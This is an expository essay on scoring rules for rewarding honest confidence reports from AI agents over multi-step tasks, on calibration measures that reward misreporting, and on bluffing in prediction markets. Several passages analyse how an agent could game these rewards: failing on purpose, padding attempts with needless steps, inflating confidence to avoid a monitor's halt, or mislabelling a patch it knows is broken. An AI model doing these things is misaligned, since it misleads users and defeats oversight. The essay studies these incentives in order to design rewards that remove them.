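A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, actions and reports in one attempt at a task. At step t, q_t is the chance that the attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes q_t as the success rate one would find by resuming the attempt many times from the same point. It therefore depends on which agent continues the attempt, and a stronger agent in the same position would have a higher q_t.

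A trainer could instead ask the agent how likely it is that its latest step was right, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined, because long tasks usually have many valid routes. Calibrated confidence in each step also doesn't determine the chance that the whole task succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps that must both succeed. Each step succeeds half of the time, so an agent that reports 0.5 for each is calibrated, and multiplying its reports gives 0.25. But the true chance that both succeed is 0.5 if they rest on the same assumption and so succeed or fail together, and 0 if the second succeeds only when the first fails.

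In general, if the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each have a 0.9 chance of success and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 0.855, rather than the 0.81 obtained by multiplying the two probabilities. Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if the earlier ones had, and beyond the first few steps, the product of the per-step probabilities understated the chance of an error-free run.

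Multiplying the chance that each step succeeds, given that all the earlier ones did, gives the exact chance of making no mistakes. But an agent that can retry may complete the task even after several mistakes. A trainer could avoid this problem by counting a step as a success whenever the task can still be completed afterwards. But judging that is about as hard as estimating q_t, so the agent may as well report q_t directly.

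### Honest reports have no predictable drift

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug in three steps. It locates the fault, writes a patch and runs some tests. A grader later checks the patch against other tests. After the first step, q₁ is 0.6. The patch then turns out well or badly with equal chance, so q₂ is either 0.8 or 0.4. After the agent runs its tests, q₃ is 0.9 or 0.7 if q₂ was 0.8, and 0.6 or 0.2 if q₂ was 0.4, again with equal chance.

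In every task, the possible next values of q_t average to its current value, because q_t is already an average over everything that could happen next. A sequence with this property is a martingale. An agent that expected its next report to average 0.7 would therefore have grounds to report 0.7 now.

Honest reports can still rise and fall a lot, and they do drift if one selects attempts by result. In the example, the third report averages 0.71 in attempts that succeed and 0.44 in attempts that fail. Someone who reads only the successful attempts will see growing confidence even if the agent was honest throughout.

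*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and other models for drift in their beliefs. A judge model read their reasoning and rated the strength of belief at each stage from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line that predicts the next change in belief from the current belief. The slope is zero for a rational reasoner, but it was positive in 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, so strong beliefs tended to grow stronger relative to weak ones. The slope averaged 0.04 on forecasting questions and 0.10 on contested opinions from a Reddit forum. At 0.10, a belief of 0.9 gains 0.04 more per step than a belief of 0.5.

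*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that the noise in the judge's ratings biases the test. Independent errors can't explain a positive slope, though, because when the judge rates one belief too high by chance, the next change looks too low, which pushes the slope down. A slope of zero would not prove honesty, since an agent that always reports 0.6 has no drift.

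The same property can help train a predictor. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, studied robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. Throughout each attempt, a small separate network predicts whether the robot will succeed. The usual method trains every prediction towards the final outcome, but they trained only the last prediction that way and trained each earlier one towards the prediction that followed it. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot arm, this improved the average Brier reward of one predictor from 0.656 to 0.808, but for another model on simulated tasks, the reward fell from 0.852 to 0.837.

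### Scoring every report

To reward the whole sequence, a trainer can score each report against the final outcome and add up the results. With the Brier reward, the total is the sum over all steps of

w_t[1 − (c_t − y)²],

where c_t is the report at step t, y is the outcome, and w_t is a positive weight that the trainer chooses in advance. Raghu and colleagues call this sum the Trajectory Proper Score, and they allow any strictly proper rule in place of the Brier reward.

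The proof that it is strictly proper takes one step at a time. Once the agent has reached step t, the attempt succeeds with probability q_t. By the calculation for a single report, the expected reward for reporting c_t is w_t[G(q_t) − (c_t − q_t)²], and no other term in the sum depends on c_t. Over the whole attempt, a dishonest agent therefore earns less than an honest one by the expected value of

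w₁(c₁ − q₁)² + w₂(c₂ − q₂)² + … + w_T(c_T − q_T)²,

where T is the number of steps. No term is negative and every weight is positive, so this loss is zero only if every report is honest. The steps may depend on one another in any way, because the argument holds separately for each history.

Raghu and colleagues give early reports more weight by default because early errors have more time to cause harm. For three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The table applies these weights to the bug-fixing agent and to an agent that always reports 0.6.

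| Step | Honest report | Weight | Expected reward if honest | Expected reward for always reporting 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.8 or 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 or 0.2 | 1/6 | 0.825 | 0.760 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.784 | 0.760 |

The agent that repeats 0.6 is calibrated, but it loses 0.024 because it ignores what it learns along the way.

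Combining the reports into one number and scoring that number can reward dishonest reports. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, an honest agent reports 0.5 and then either 0.7 or 0.3. The average is 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the agent's final belief. If the trainer scores the average, the agent can score 0.01 higher by exaggerating its second report to 0.9 or 0.1, which brings the average to exactly 0.7 or 0.3. If the trainer scores the lowest report, the agent can inflate the others without penalty.

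Raghu and colleagues used their score to evaluate Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, without training the model on that score. They also rescaled the model's stated confidence with a curve fitted to other attempts. The table gives the average log reward over finished attempts, alongside the reward for always reporting the overall success rate.

| Tasks | Success rate | Stated confidence | Rescaled confidence | Always the success rate | AUROC, stated → rescaled |
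|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (questions that need several facts) | 84.2% | −0.569 | −0.425 | −0.436 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
| Tau2-Bench (conversations with simulated users) | 44.3% | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | −2.642 | −0.677 | −0.679 | 0.56 → 0.54 |

On Tau2-Bench, the model mostly reported confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, although it failed more than half of the tasks. Rescaling turned these values into 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. AUROC barely changed because the order of the reports stayed almost the same.

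The large gain in log reward mostly reflects reports of near certainty. An agent that always reported 0.95 would have earned about −1.69, so the rest of the −6.35 must come from reports closer to 1 in attempts that failed. Rescaling raised the average Brier reward from 0.457 to 0.757, but always reporting the success rate earned 0.753, so the model's rescaled confidence gave almost no information about which attempts would succeed.

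### Policies, weights and stopping rules

The proof takes the agent's behaviour as fixed, but an agent can act to make its earlier reports come true. For example, a report of 0.2 at the first step earns a Brier reward of 0.96 if the attempt fails and only 0.36 if it succeeds. As with a single answer, an agent trained on the confidence reward alone may therefore gain by failing on purpose. A separate reward for success removes this incentive if it is at least as large as the sum of the weights. Training also changes the agent, and therefore q_t, so reports that were accurate for an earlier version can become too low or too high.

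The weights can cause trouble even if the agent never acts strategically. Raghu and colleagues state their theorem for attempts of a fixed length, but their default weights depend on how long each attempt lasted. The first report has a weight of 1/2 in a three-step attempt and 1/5 in a nine-step attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds half of the time, and its successes take three steps while its failures take nine. Its first report then counts for more when it succeeds, and the report with the highest expected reward is

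(0.5 × 1/2) / (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/5) = 0.71,

although the honest report is 0.5. An agent that controls the length of the attempt can also add needless steps to dilute a bad first report.

A trainer can restore honesty by making each weight depend only on the step number, because the weight is then unrelated to the agent's report. But the total reward now depends on the number of steps, so adding a constant to the reward, which makes no difference with a single report, can change the agent's behavior. With the reward 1 − (c − y)², every extra report adds to the total, so the agent gains by prolonging the attempt, while with −(c − y)², every extra report subtracts from it, so the agent gains by finishing early.

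Stopping rules are a problem when they depend on the reports, because an agent rewarded for its own reports can gain by avoiding a halt. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues propose halting a robot when its predicted chance of failure passes a limit, which they set so that successful attempts rarely trigger it. Training gives their predictor no such incentive because it learns from recorded attempts.

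Suppose a monitor halts any attempt whose confidence falls below 0.5, and halted attempts earn no confidence reward. Consider the reward for one report:

- With 1 − (c − y)², an agent with a belief of 0.4 earns nothing for honesty and 0.75 on average for reporting 0.5, so it overstates its confidence.
- With −(c − y)², an agent with a belief of 0.6 loses 0.24 on average for honesty and nothing for reporting 0.49, so it understates its confidence.

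If the trainer counts halted attempts as failures, a low report even helps to bring about the failure it predicts.

### Attempts that never finish

Many benchmarks cut an attempt off after a set number of steps. An evaluator who drops the unfinished attempts will judge the agent mostly on easier tasks. Raghu and colleagues recommend estimating the chance that each unfinished attempt would have succeeded, for example by resuming it several times. The evaluator then averages the rewards for success and failure, weighted by that chance. Honest reporting remains optimal if the cut-off gives no information about the outcome beyond what is in the history. A fixed limit meets this condition, but a monitor that halts doubtful attempts can violate it.

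Scoring every unfinished attempt as a failure takes less computation. The agent then gets the best expected score by reporting the chance that it will succeed within the step limit. If an agent has a 0.6 chance of eventual success, but a third of those successes would take too many steps, it should report 0.4. This is the right number for a user who imposes the same limit, but too low for one who would let the agent continue.

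On HotpotQA, which had a limit of seven steps, Raghu and colleagues resumed 100 unfinished attempts up to ten times each and obtained usable estimates of the chance of success for 87. The estimates averaged 0.24. About 68% of the attempts never succeeded, but 23% succeeded in more than half of their continuations. Using these estimates instead of counting every attempt as a failure lowered the log reward for the rescaled confidence from −0.469 to −0.574.

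The choice had a larger effect on WebShop, a set of online shopping tasks. Of 500 attempts, 163 finished, 145 reached the 30-step limit, and 192 ended because the agent wrote something the software could not read. The researchers excluded the last group because malformed output is a sign that the agent was struggling. Counting the 145 cut-off attempts as failures raised the average log reward from −0.816 to −0.657, although the agent had not performed any better. Its rescaled confidence was mostly low, and low confidence scores well when an attempt is counted as a failure. Another measure of confidence, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, averaged above 0.5, and its score fell by 2.07.

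### Paying for improvements

A trainer might prefer to pay each report for how much it improves on the previous one, so that the reward shows which step added information. Write S_t for the score of the report at step t, and S₀ for the score of a starting forecast that the trainer supplies. Over three steps, the payments add up to

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) = S₃ − S₀.

The scores of the first two reports cancel in the sum, so only the last report affects the total. Suppose the bug-fixing agent reports 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the attempt succeeds, and the starting forecast was 0.5. The Brier payments are 0.09, 0.12 and −0.05, for a total of 0.16. If the agent had reported 0.1, 1 and 0.7 instead, the payments would have been −0.56, 0.81 and −0.09, and the total would still be 0.16.

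A myopic agent would report honestly at each step, because it cannot change the previous score. An agent that maximises the total has a reason to be honest only in its last report, because the scores of its earlier reports cancel. Market scoring rules use the same payments with several forecasters, and those scores need not cancel for each forecaster.

The scores cancel only partially if the payments have different weights, as they often do in reinforcement learning, where later rewards are discounted. If each payment has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the three scores end up with weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81. All three are positive, so honesty is again the only best policy, though the incentive to report honestly early on is weak. If later payments had more weight than earlier ones, the first score would have a negative weight, and the agent would gain from making its first report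 as bad as possible.

Rewarding only the last report can be enough if the trainer just wants a well-informed final judgement. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) analyses a forecaster who must make an effort to learn and can hide both the effort and the findings. Rewarding one final report motivates as much effort as any scheme with repeated reports if a finding would settle the question, or if findings can point in only one direction. If findings are inconclusive and can point either way, rewards that depend on when the forecaster reports sometimes motivate more effort.

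### Asking how much a forecaster expects to learn

Scoring every report reveals what a forecaster believes at each step, but not how much he expects to learn later. Chambers and Lambert (2021), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, consider people about to take a pass-fail test. Two of them give themselves a 0.5 chance of passing. One expects to know how he did as soon as he finishes, while the other expects to learn nothing more until he sees the result. If Brier rewards are given for reports before and after the test, each maximizes his expected reward only by reporting honestly, but both report 0.5 before the test.

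An experimenter could also ask each person to predict his own later report and score that prediction, but this would give him a reason to distort the later report. Suppose he predicted 0.8 and now believes 0.7. With a squared-error penalty on both, a report of c has an expected loss of (c − 0.7)² on the test result and (c − 0.8)² on his prediction, plus a constant that doesn't depend on c. He minimizes the total by reporting 0.75 instead of the 0.7 he believes. The robot predictors don't have this problem because the training algorithm holds the next prediction fixed while it adjusts the current one.

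Chambers and Lambert solve the problem by setting the later score against a random fixed payment. In their simplest case, the person will learn either everything or nothing from taking the test. Beforehand, he reports his chance of passing, p, and his chance of learning everything, α. Afterwards, he reports his new belief. If his first answers are honest, he can expect the later report to earn a Brier reward of

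1 − (1 − α)p(1 − p).

Once the result is known, the experimenter draws a number B between 0 and 1. If B is above this expected reward, the person receives B. Otherwise, he receives the actual reward for his later report. In either case, he also receives a Brier reward for p.

With p = 0.5, a forecaster who expects to learn nothing should prefer any fixed payment above 0.75 to a reward that depends on the test result, while one who expects to learn everything should never prefer a fixed payment. If the forecaster overstates α, he may miss a fixed payment worth more to him than the reward, and if he understates it, he may receive one worth less. His later report can affect only the reward, so he has no reason to distort that report. Chambers and Lambert extend the method to any number of reports and to forecasters who expect to learn only part of the answer.

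## Rewarding the calibration of a whole record of reports

When a trainer adds up individual scores, no report affects the reward for another. Calibration, however, is a property of many reports together, since one report of 0.7 and one outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Developers often judge models by their expected calibration error (ECE), so a trainer might directly reward a low ECE over the whole record. The effect of each report on the reward then depends on the others, and a forecaster can sometimes lower her ECE by reporting a probability she does not believe.

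### Three requirements for a calibration measure

A calibration measure is a formula that computes an error from a record of reports and outcomes. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) studied forecasters who predict a series of events and see each outcome before making the next prediction. They wanted a calibration measure to have three properties.

- Truthful: a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them.
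- Complete: the average error of a calibrated forecaster shrinks to zero as the record grows.
- Sound: the average error of a miscalibrated forecaster does not shrink to zero.

It is easy to satisfy two of the three. A formula that always gives zero is truthful and complete, but it is not sound, because it cannot detect miscalibration. The average squared error, (c − y)², is truthful and sound, because it is the Brier reward turned into a penalty. It is not complete, because a forecaster who correctly reports 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin has an average squared error of 0.25 however long she continues. ECE passes Haghtalab and colleagues' tests for completeness and soundness, which mainly concern forecasters who repeat a single probability, but it is not truthful.

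### Repairing bad luck

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, use three blocks of events to show the problem, adapting an example from Haghtalab and colleagues. The first block consists of fair coin flips, the second of events that certainly won't happen, and the third of events that certainly will. The forecaster knows this in advance. Suppose each block has four events, heads counts as 1, and three of the four flips land on heads.

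| | Outcomes | Honest reports | Repaired reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Certain zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Certain ones | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| ECE | | 0.083 | 0 |
| Average Brier reward | | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The honest forecaster reported 0.5 four times, and the event happened three times. Her reports were therefore off by 0.25 on a third of her record, which gives an ECE of 0.083. The other forecaster saw that too many coins had landed on heads, so she reported 0.5 for two events that she knew wouldn't happen. Three of the six events for which she reported 0.5 then happened, and her ECE was zero. If only one coin had landed on heads, she would have reported 0.5 for two events that she knew would happen. The later blocks are long enough to balance any result of the coin flips,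 so her ECE is always zero, while the honest forecaster's averages 0.0625. Under the Brier reward, each false report would have lowered her reward by 0.25.

A coding agent that sees its test results as it works could do the same. If more of its doubtful patches pass than it expected, it can report 0.5 for a patch it knows is broken. This makes its record look better calibrated but misleads the user about that patch.

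The advantage of repairing shrinks as the number of events grows, because luck evens out. With 100 events in each block, the honest forecaster's ECE averages 0.013. Events with certain outcomes make the repair easy, but they aren't necessary. Haghtalab and colleagues also studied smooth calibration error, which treats nearby reports alike instead of sorting them into separate groups. They prove that strategic reporting beats honesty over long series of independent events whenever the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The honest forecaster's total error grows with the square root of the number of events, while a strategic forecaster can limit the growth to a power of the logarithm of that number.

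### Why no measure removes the incentive entirely

Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful for sequential reports, even if the events are independent and the forecaster knows every probability.

The reason is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of the record. Suppose ten fair coin flips are followed by ten events that are certain to happen. With a chance of 1 in 1,024, every flip comes up 0. If the forecaster stays honest, her record then has ten reports of 0.5 for events that didn't happen and ten reports of 1 for events that did, so it looks badly miscalibrated. If she instead reports 0.5 for the certain events, half of her twenty reports of 0.5 come true and the record looks perfect. For long enough records of this kind, a complete and sound measure gives the second record a lower error. She can therefore lower her expected error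 by reporting honestly unless every flip comes up 0, and reporting 0.5 for the certain events if it does.

Some measures depend on the order of the entries in a record, so the full proof compares two ways of generating a record. In the calibrated record, every report is 0.5 and every outcome is a fair coin flip. In the miscalibrated record, each entry is equally likely to be a report of 0.5 for an event that doesn't happen or a report of 1 for an event that does.

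1. If the records are long enough, a complete and sound measure gives the miscalibrated one a higher expected error.
2. Start with the calibrated record and replace its entries with miscalibrated ones, one at a time from the beginning. At least one replacement must raise the expected error.
3. That replacement makes a difference only when the outcome is 1, where it changes the report from 0.5 to 1. So after at least one possible history, a report of 1 leads to a higher expected error than a report of 0.5.
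4. Now imagine a forecaster who may reach this history, knows that the next event is certain, and expects fair coin flips afterwards. The honest report is 1, but 0.5 has a lower expected error.

This proof guarantees only a very small incentive, because the history in question may be very unlikely. For 20 reports, it is about one five-millionth of the difference in expected error between the two kinds of record. Gokul and colleagues also show that the incentive cannot keep falling by a fixed percentage, even 1%, with each additional report.

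They extend the theorem to the weaker definitions of completeness and soundness that Haghtalab and colleagues used, if truthfulness must also hold for events that depend on one another. If the events happen three quarters of the time, then under any exactly truthful measure, a forecaster who always reports 0.75 has an expected error at least a third as large as one who always reports 0.5. This holds for every length of record, so the error from reporting 0.75 can't vanish as the record grows unless the error from reporting 0.5 does too. Pahan Dewasurendra reached related results independently.

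### How small the incentive can be

The theorem does not rule out measures that are almost truthful. Haghtalab and colleagues proposed the first, which computes the smooth calibration error on every subset of the record and averages the results. A forecaster who balances her whole record will usually leave a random subset of it unbalanced. In the record of twelve events above, the two false reports eliminate the ordinary ECE but reduce the averaged error by only a sixth. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

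Gokul and colleagues get much closer to exact truthfulness by ignoring small errors. They take an existing measure, subtract a tolerance τ, and count any negative result as zero. An honest forecaster is then very unlikely to have any error left to repair. One measure they use is kernel calibration error, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares every pair of reports, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. For T reports, the most that a forecaster can gain by misreporting is

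¼ · exp(−Tτ²/8),

provided that Tτ² is at least 32. With a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 0.005 for 3,200 reports and less than one millionth for 10,000. But for a single task with 100 reports, the guarantee begins only at a tolerance of about 0.57, which would excuse severe miscalibration.

A tolerance also removes much of the reason to be honest, because every forecaster whose error stays below it gets the same result. Gokul and colleagues' second version adds the average squared error with a small weight. Under this version, an honest forecaster's error in long records is within a factor very close to 1 of the best achievable. When the calibration part is zero, only the squared error gives forecasters a reason to be honest.

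### When all reports come before any outcome

A forecaster who must submit every report before seeing any outcome cannot adjust later reports to offset earlier bad luck, but she can still lower her ECE by giving less informative reports. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose probabilities all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If the ECE groups only identical reports, each honest report forms its own group, and its distance from the outcome is at least 1/3. With 100 events spread evenly over this range, honest reports have an average ECE of 0.48, while reporting 0.5 every time gives 0.04. Researchers usually group similar reports. With groups 0.1 wide, the average for honest reports falls to about 0.08, which is still twice the average for reporting 0.5 every time.

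Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful in this setting if the outcomes are independent. It picks a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and splits the reports into those below and those above. In each group, it adds up the differences between report and outcome and squares the total. The error is the sum of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all cut-offs.

The proof relies on the fact that the variances of independent events add up. If p is the true probability of an event, its variance is p(1 − p). Whichever way the reports split, the expected error is

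(squared bias of each group's total, added up)/T² + (sum of p(1 − p) over all events)/T².

Honest reporting reduces the first part to zero, and the second part doesn't depend on the reports. Ordinary grouped errors don't have this property because they divide each group's total by the group's size, so a forecaster can reduce the effect of chance by putting more reports into one group.

The measure removes the advantage of vague reports but gives little reward for informative ones. For a random sample of 100 events from the range above, honest reports have an expected error of 0.0024, compared with 0.0025 for always reporting 0.5.

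Both conditions matter. If the forecaster sees outcomes along the way, the repair from the three-block example also lowers the error here, from 1/144 to zero. Independence can fail when a model writes several responses to one question, because responses with the same answer are either all correct or all incorrect. Suppose two responses give the same answer, which is correct with probability 0.7. Reporting 0.7 for both gives an expected error of 0.21, while reporting 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other lowers it to 0.176.

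Another problem, which Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, is that a model that chooses its answer can reduce the p(1 − p) part by choosing one that is less likely to be right. They restore truthfulness by adding to the error the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of answers. The expected error of honest reports is then proportional to the average of 1 − q², where q is the chance that the chosen answer is right. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, as with RLCR.

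### Measuring calibration and rewarding it

ECE is still useful as a measurement. For example, Damani and colleagues rewarded each answer separately and computed the ECE afterwards, so their model could not increase its reward by manipulating the ECE. However, a developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest ECE is indirectly rewarding low ECE, and may select a version with vaguer reports.

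Comparisons between models can also depend on how an evaluator groups the reports. Lu and colleagues compared versions of one image classifier and found that the relationship between ECE and predictive quality reversed when they used 5 groups instead of 2,000. Their truthful measures gave much more stable rankings.

At least one published training method for language models uses calibration error over groups of questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, group multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gives to its preferred option, then train the model to move that probability towards the group's accuracy. Combined with ordinary training on the questions and answers, this raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 3.1 from 62% to 83% and lowered its ECE from 0.20 to 0.09. With the calibration objective alone, the model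 guessed at random, so its ECE was close to zero but it got only 25% of the four-option questions right.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests limiting ECE instead. During training, a model's ECE on a separate set of factual questions could not rise more than a fixed amount above the original model's. This would put less pressure on the model than a reward, but a model that reached the limit could still get back under it by giving vaguer reports.

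Other methods use the accuracy of a group of responses as a target for each report. One report still doesn't affect the reward for another, as it would if the method rewarded a low calibration error over the group. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that such a target makes sense when a model states its confidence before it answers, because the right target is then the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. If the model states its confidence afterwards, the target should be whether that particular answer is right.

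Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*) mix the two targets and penalise the absolute distance between the report and the mixture. As Tan and colleagues note, this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of the answers to a question are right and the model can't tell which ones. With equal weights, the mixture is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The model then minimises its expected penalty by reporting 0.85, although the honest report is 0.7.

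In practice, the method still produced fairly well-calibrated reports. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Target for each report | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Group accuracy and own correctness | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Group accuracy only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Own correctness only | 58.7% | 0.138 |

The average over a group varies less by chance than a single verdict, which may help training, but it doesn't reward a model for distinguishing its right answers to a question from its wrong ones.

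Two other methods reward patterns within a group of responses. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does not use stated confidence and rewards a model when its correct responses agree with one another and its incorrect ones disagree. Tan and colleagues describe a reward from Luo and colleagues based on how the error rate rises as a user accepts less confident answers. That error rate depends only on how the reports rank the answers, so a model that reports 0.2 and 0.1 for two answers earns the same reward as one that reports 0.9 and 0.8.

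## Why forecasters mislead each other in prediction markets

A prediction market combines what several people know into one public probability. Many markets pay each forecaster for how much her forecast improves on the previous one. Under this rule, someone who reports only once does best by being honest. But a forecaster who can report, wait for others to respond and report again sometimes earns far more by misleading them first.

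### Market scoring rules

The economist Robin Hanson designed the payment scheme, called a market scoring rule. The operator sets a starting forecast. Forecasters then arrive one at a time, and each may replace the current forecast with her own. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives the score of her own forecast and pays the score of the one she replaced. With the Brier reward, someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it doesn't. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) note that an operator can run the same scheme by selling a security that pays $1 if the event happens. A forecaster then moves the forecast to 0.7 by buying until the price reaches $0.70.

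Each forecaster in effect pays the one before her, so the operator pays only for the difference between the last forecast and the first. If the first forecast is 0.5, the operator pays at most 0.25 with the Brier reward and 0.69 with the log reward. This subsidy gives informed people a reason to take part. Without it, one trader's gain is another's loss, and a rational trader would be suspicious of anyone willing to bet against her. *Evidence Markets* (2026) still describes market scoring rules as the main tool of academic research on prediction markets, and the log version as the standard.

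The scheme is incentive compatible only for myopic forecasters. At her last report, a forecaster can't change the score she has to pay, so she does best by reporting honestly, which maximises her own score. At an earlier report, she may be able to influence the forecast she will later replace, and so the score she will have to pay.

The simplest case has three rounds, in which Alice reports, Bob reports, and Alice reports again. Write S₀ for the score of the starting forecast and S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the scores of the three reports. Alice's total payment is

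(S₁ − S₀) + (S₃ − S₂).

If Alice had made all three reports herself, the scores of the first two would cancel, as they do when a trainer rewards a single forecaster for improvements. But here S₂ is Bob's score, and Alice earns more when it is low.

### How Alice profits from a lie

Suppose there are two hidden bits, and the event happens if exactly one of them is 1. Alice sees the first bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Bob sees the second, which is 1 with probability 0.6. Both know these probabilities. The market forecast starts at 0.5, and the market pays each forecaster according to how much they improve its Brier score.

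If Alice sees a 0, the event happens only if Bob's bit is 1, so her honest report is 0.6. If she sees a 1, her honest report is 0.4. If Bob trusts her report, he can infer her bit from it, combine it with his own and move the forecast to 0 or 1. The table shows what each can expect when Alice has seen a 0.

| Alice's first report | Her first payment | Bob's report | Bob's payment | Her second payment | Her total |
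|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.01 | Certain and right | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 (misreport) | −0.03 | Certain and wrong | −0.72 | 1 | 0.97 |

An honest report from Bob leaves Alice nothing to improve, while a false one predicts with certainty the opposite of what will happen. Alice can still work out Bob's bit from the false report, so she corrects the forecast and earns the full difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1. Together they earn 0.25 either way, because the final forecast is perfect. The lie changes who gets the money and leaves the public forecast completely wrong until Alice corrects it.

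Chen, Reeves and colleagues give an example in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* in which Alice and Bob each see a coin flip and forecast whether both coins landed on heads. Suppose Alice has tails but reports as if she had heads. If Bob has heads and trusts her report, he moves the forecast to 1. Alice then moves it to 0 and, under the log reward, collects an infinite payment.

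### What happens if Bob expects a lie

Bob would not trust Alice if he understood her incentives. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Honesty is not an equilibrium in the game with two bits, because if Bob expects Alice to be honest, she can gain by lying. She can't gain by always lying either, because Bob could reverse her reports.

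A bluff can work in equilibrium if Bob can't tell when Alice is bluffing. Chen and colleagues work this out for the coin game with the log reward, allowing Alice only to be honest or to report as if she had heads. With fair coins, she is honest two thirds of the time and reports as if she had heads the other third, whatever her coin shows. When Bob has heads and Alice appears to have heads too, he moves the forecast to 0.75 instead of 1. Because Bob is this cautious, bluffing is as profitable for Alice as honesty when she has tails. The market's forecast is still less accurate, because Bob can no longer rely on her report when it is true.

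Alice can also withhold information. In the game with two bits, suppose her first report indicates her true bit only 55% of the time, and Bob knows this. After her report, the forecast is 0.51 or 0.49, and Bob moves it to 0.55 or 0.45. His small move reveals his bit, so Alice can then move the forecast to 0 or 1, whichever is correct. On average she earns 0.248 of the available 0.25. If her first report revealed nothing, she would earn only 0.01, because Bob's bit alone leaves the probability at 0.5, so he wouldn't move the forecast and she would never learn his bit.

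This calculation assumes that Alice sticks to her 55%, even though she would earn more by lying once she has seen her bit. In *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*, Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) study a version of the game in which she must commit to such a strategy in advance. They prove that her best commitment is also part of an equilibrium in the ordinary market, up to a negligible error. They compare her first report to persuasion because she chooses how much to reveal based on how it will affect Bob's report.

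### When honesty survives

Ban (2017), in *Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions*, derives a condition for honesty in the three-round game with a binary event and the log reward. Write p for Alice's belief, q for what Bob's own information suggests, and m(p, q) for the forecast that combines the two. At the honest report, a small change in what Alice reports should have no first-order effect on her expected total. According to Ban, this requires

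m(p, q) = p or dm/dp = 0.

Bob's information adds nothing to Alice's in the first case, and hers adds nothing to his in the second. Honesty would then be optimal only if one of them already knew everything the other knew.

This condition is too strict because the derivation treats Bob's information as fixed but still gives the event Alice's original probability, p. The event is more likely when Bob's information favours it. If Alice averages over what Bob might know and uses the right probability in each case, the first-order effects always cancel at the honest report. A small lie then loses her some amount and correcting Bob gains her another, both proportional to the square of the lie's size. Lying is worthwhile only if the gain is larger than the loss.

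Suppose Alice and Bob forecast whether a machine has a fault, which has a prior probability of 50%. Each runs a separate test that is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. The tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true state is known, one result doesn't help predict the other. If Alice's test finds a fault, her honest report is 0.9. If she reports 0.1 instead, she loses 1.76 in expected log reward. Bob trusts her, so he reports 0.5 if his own test finds a fault and about 0.01 if it doesn't. Alice then gains only 0.79 on average by correcting his report, so lying lowers her expected total reward by 0.97.

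Chen and colleagues prove that with the log reward and conditionally independent signals, the only equilibrium is for everyone to report honestly at the first opportunity. They assume that every signal is informative and that no two signals lead to the same belief. The result holds for any finite number of forecasters and rounds.

1. Bob reports once and is honest. Alice's last report is honest too, and by then she knows both signals. The total payment is therefore fixed, and Alice does best by leaving as little as possible for Bob.
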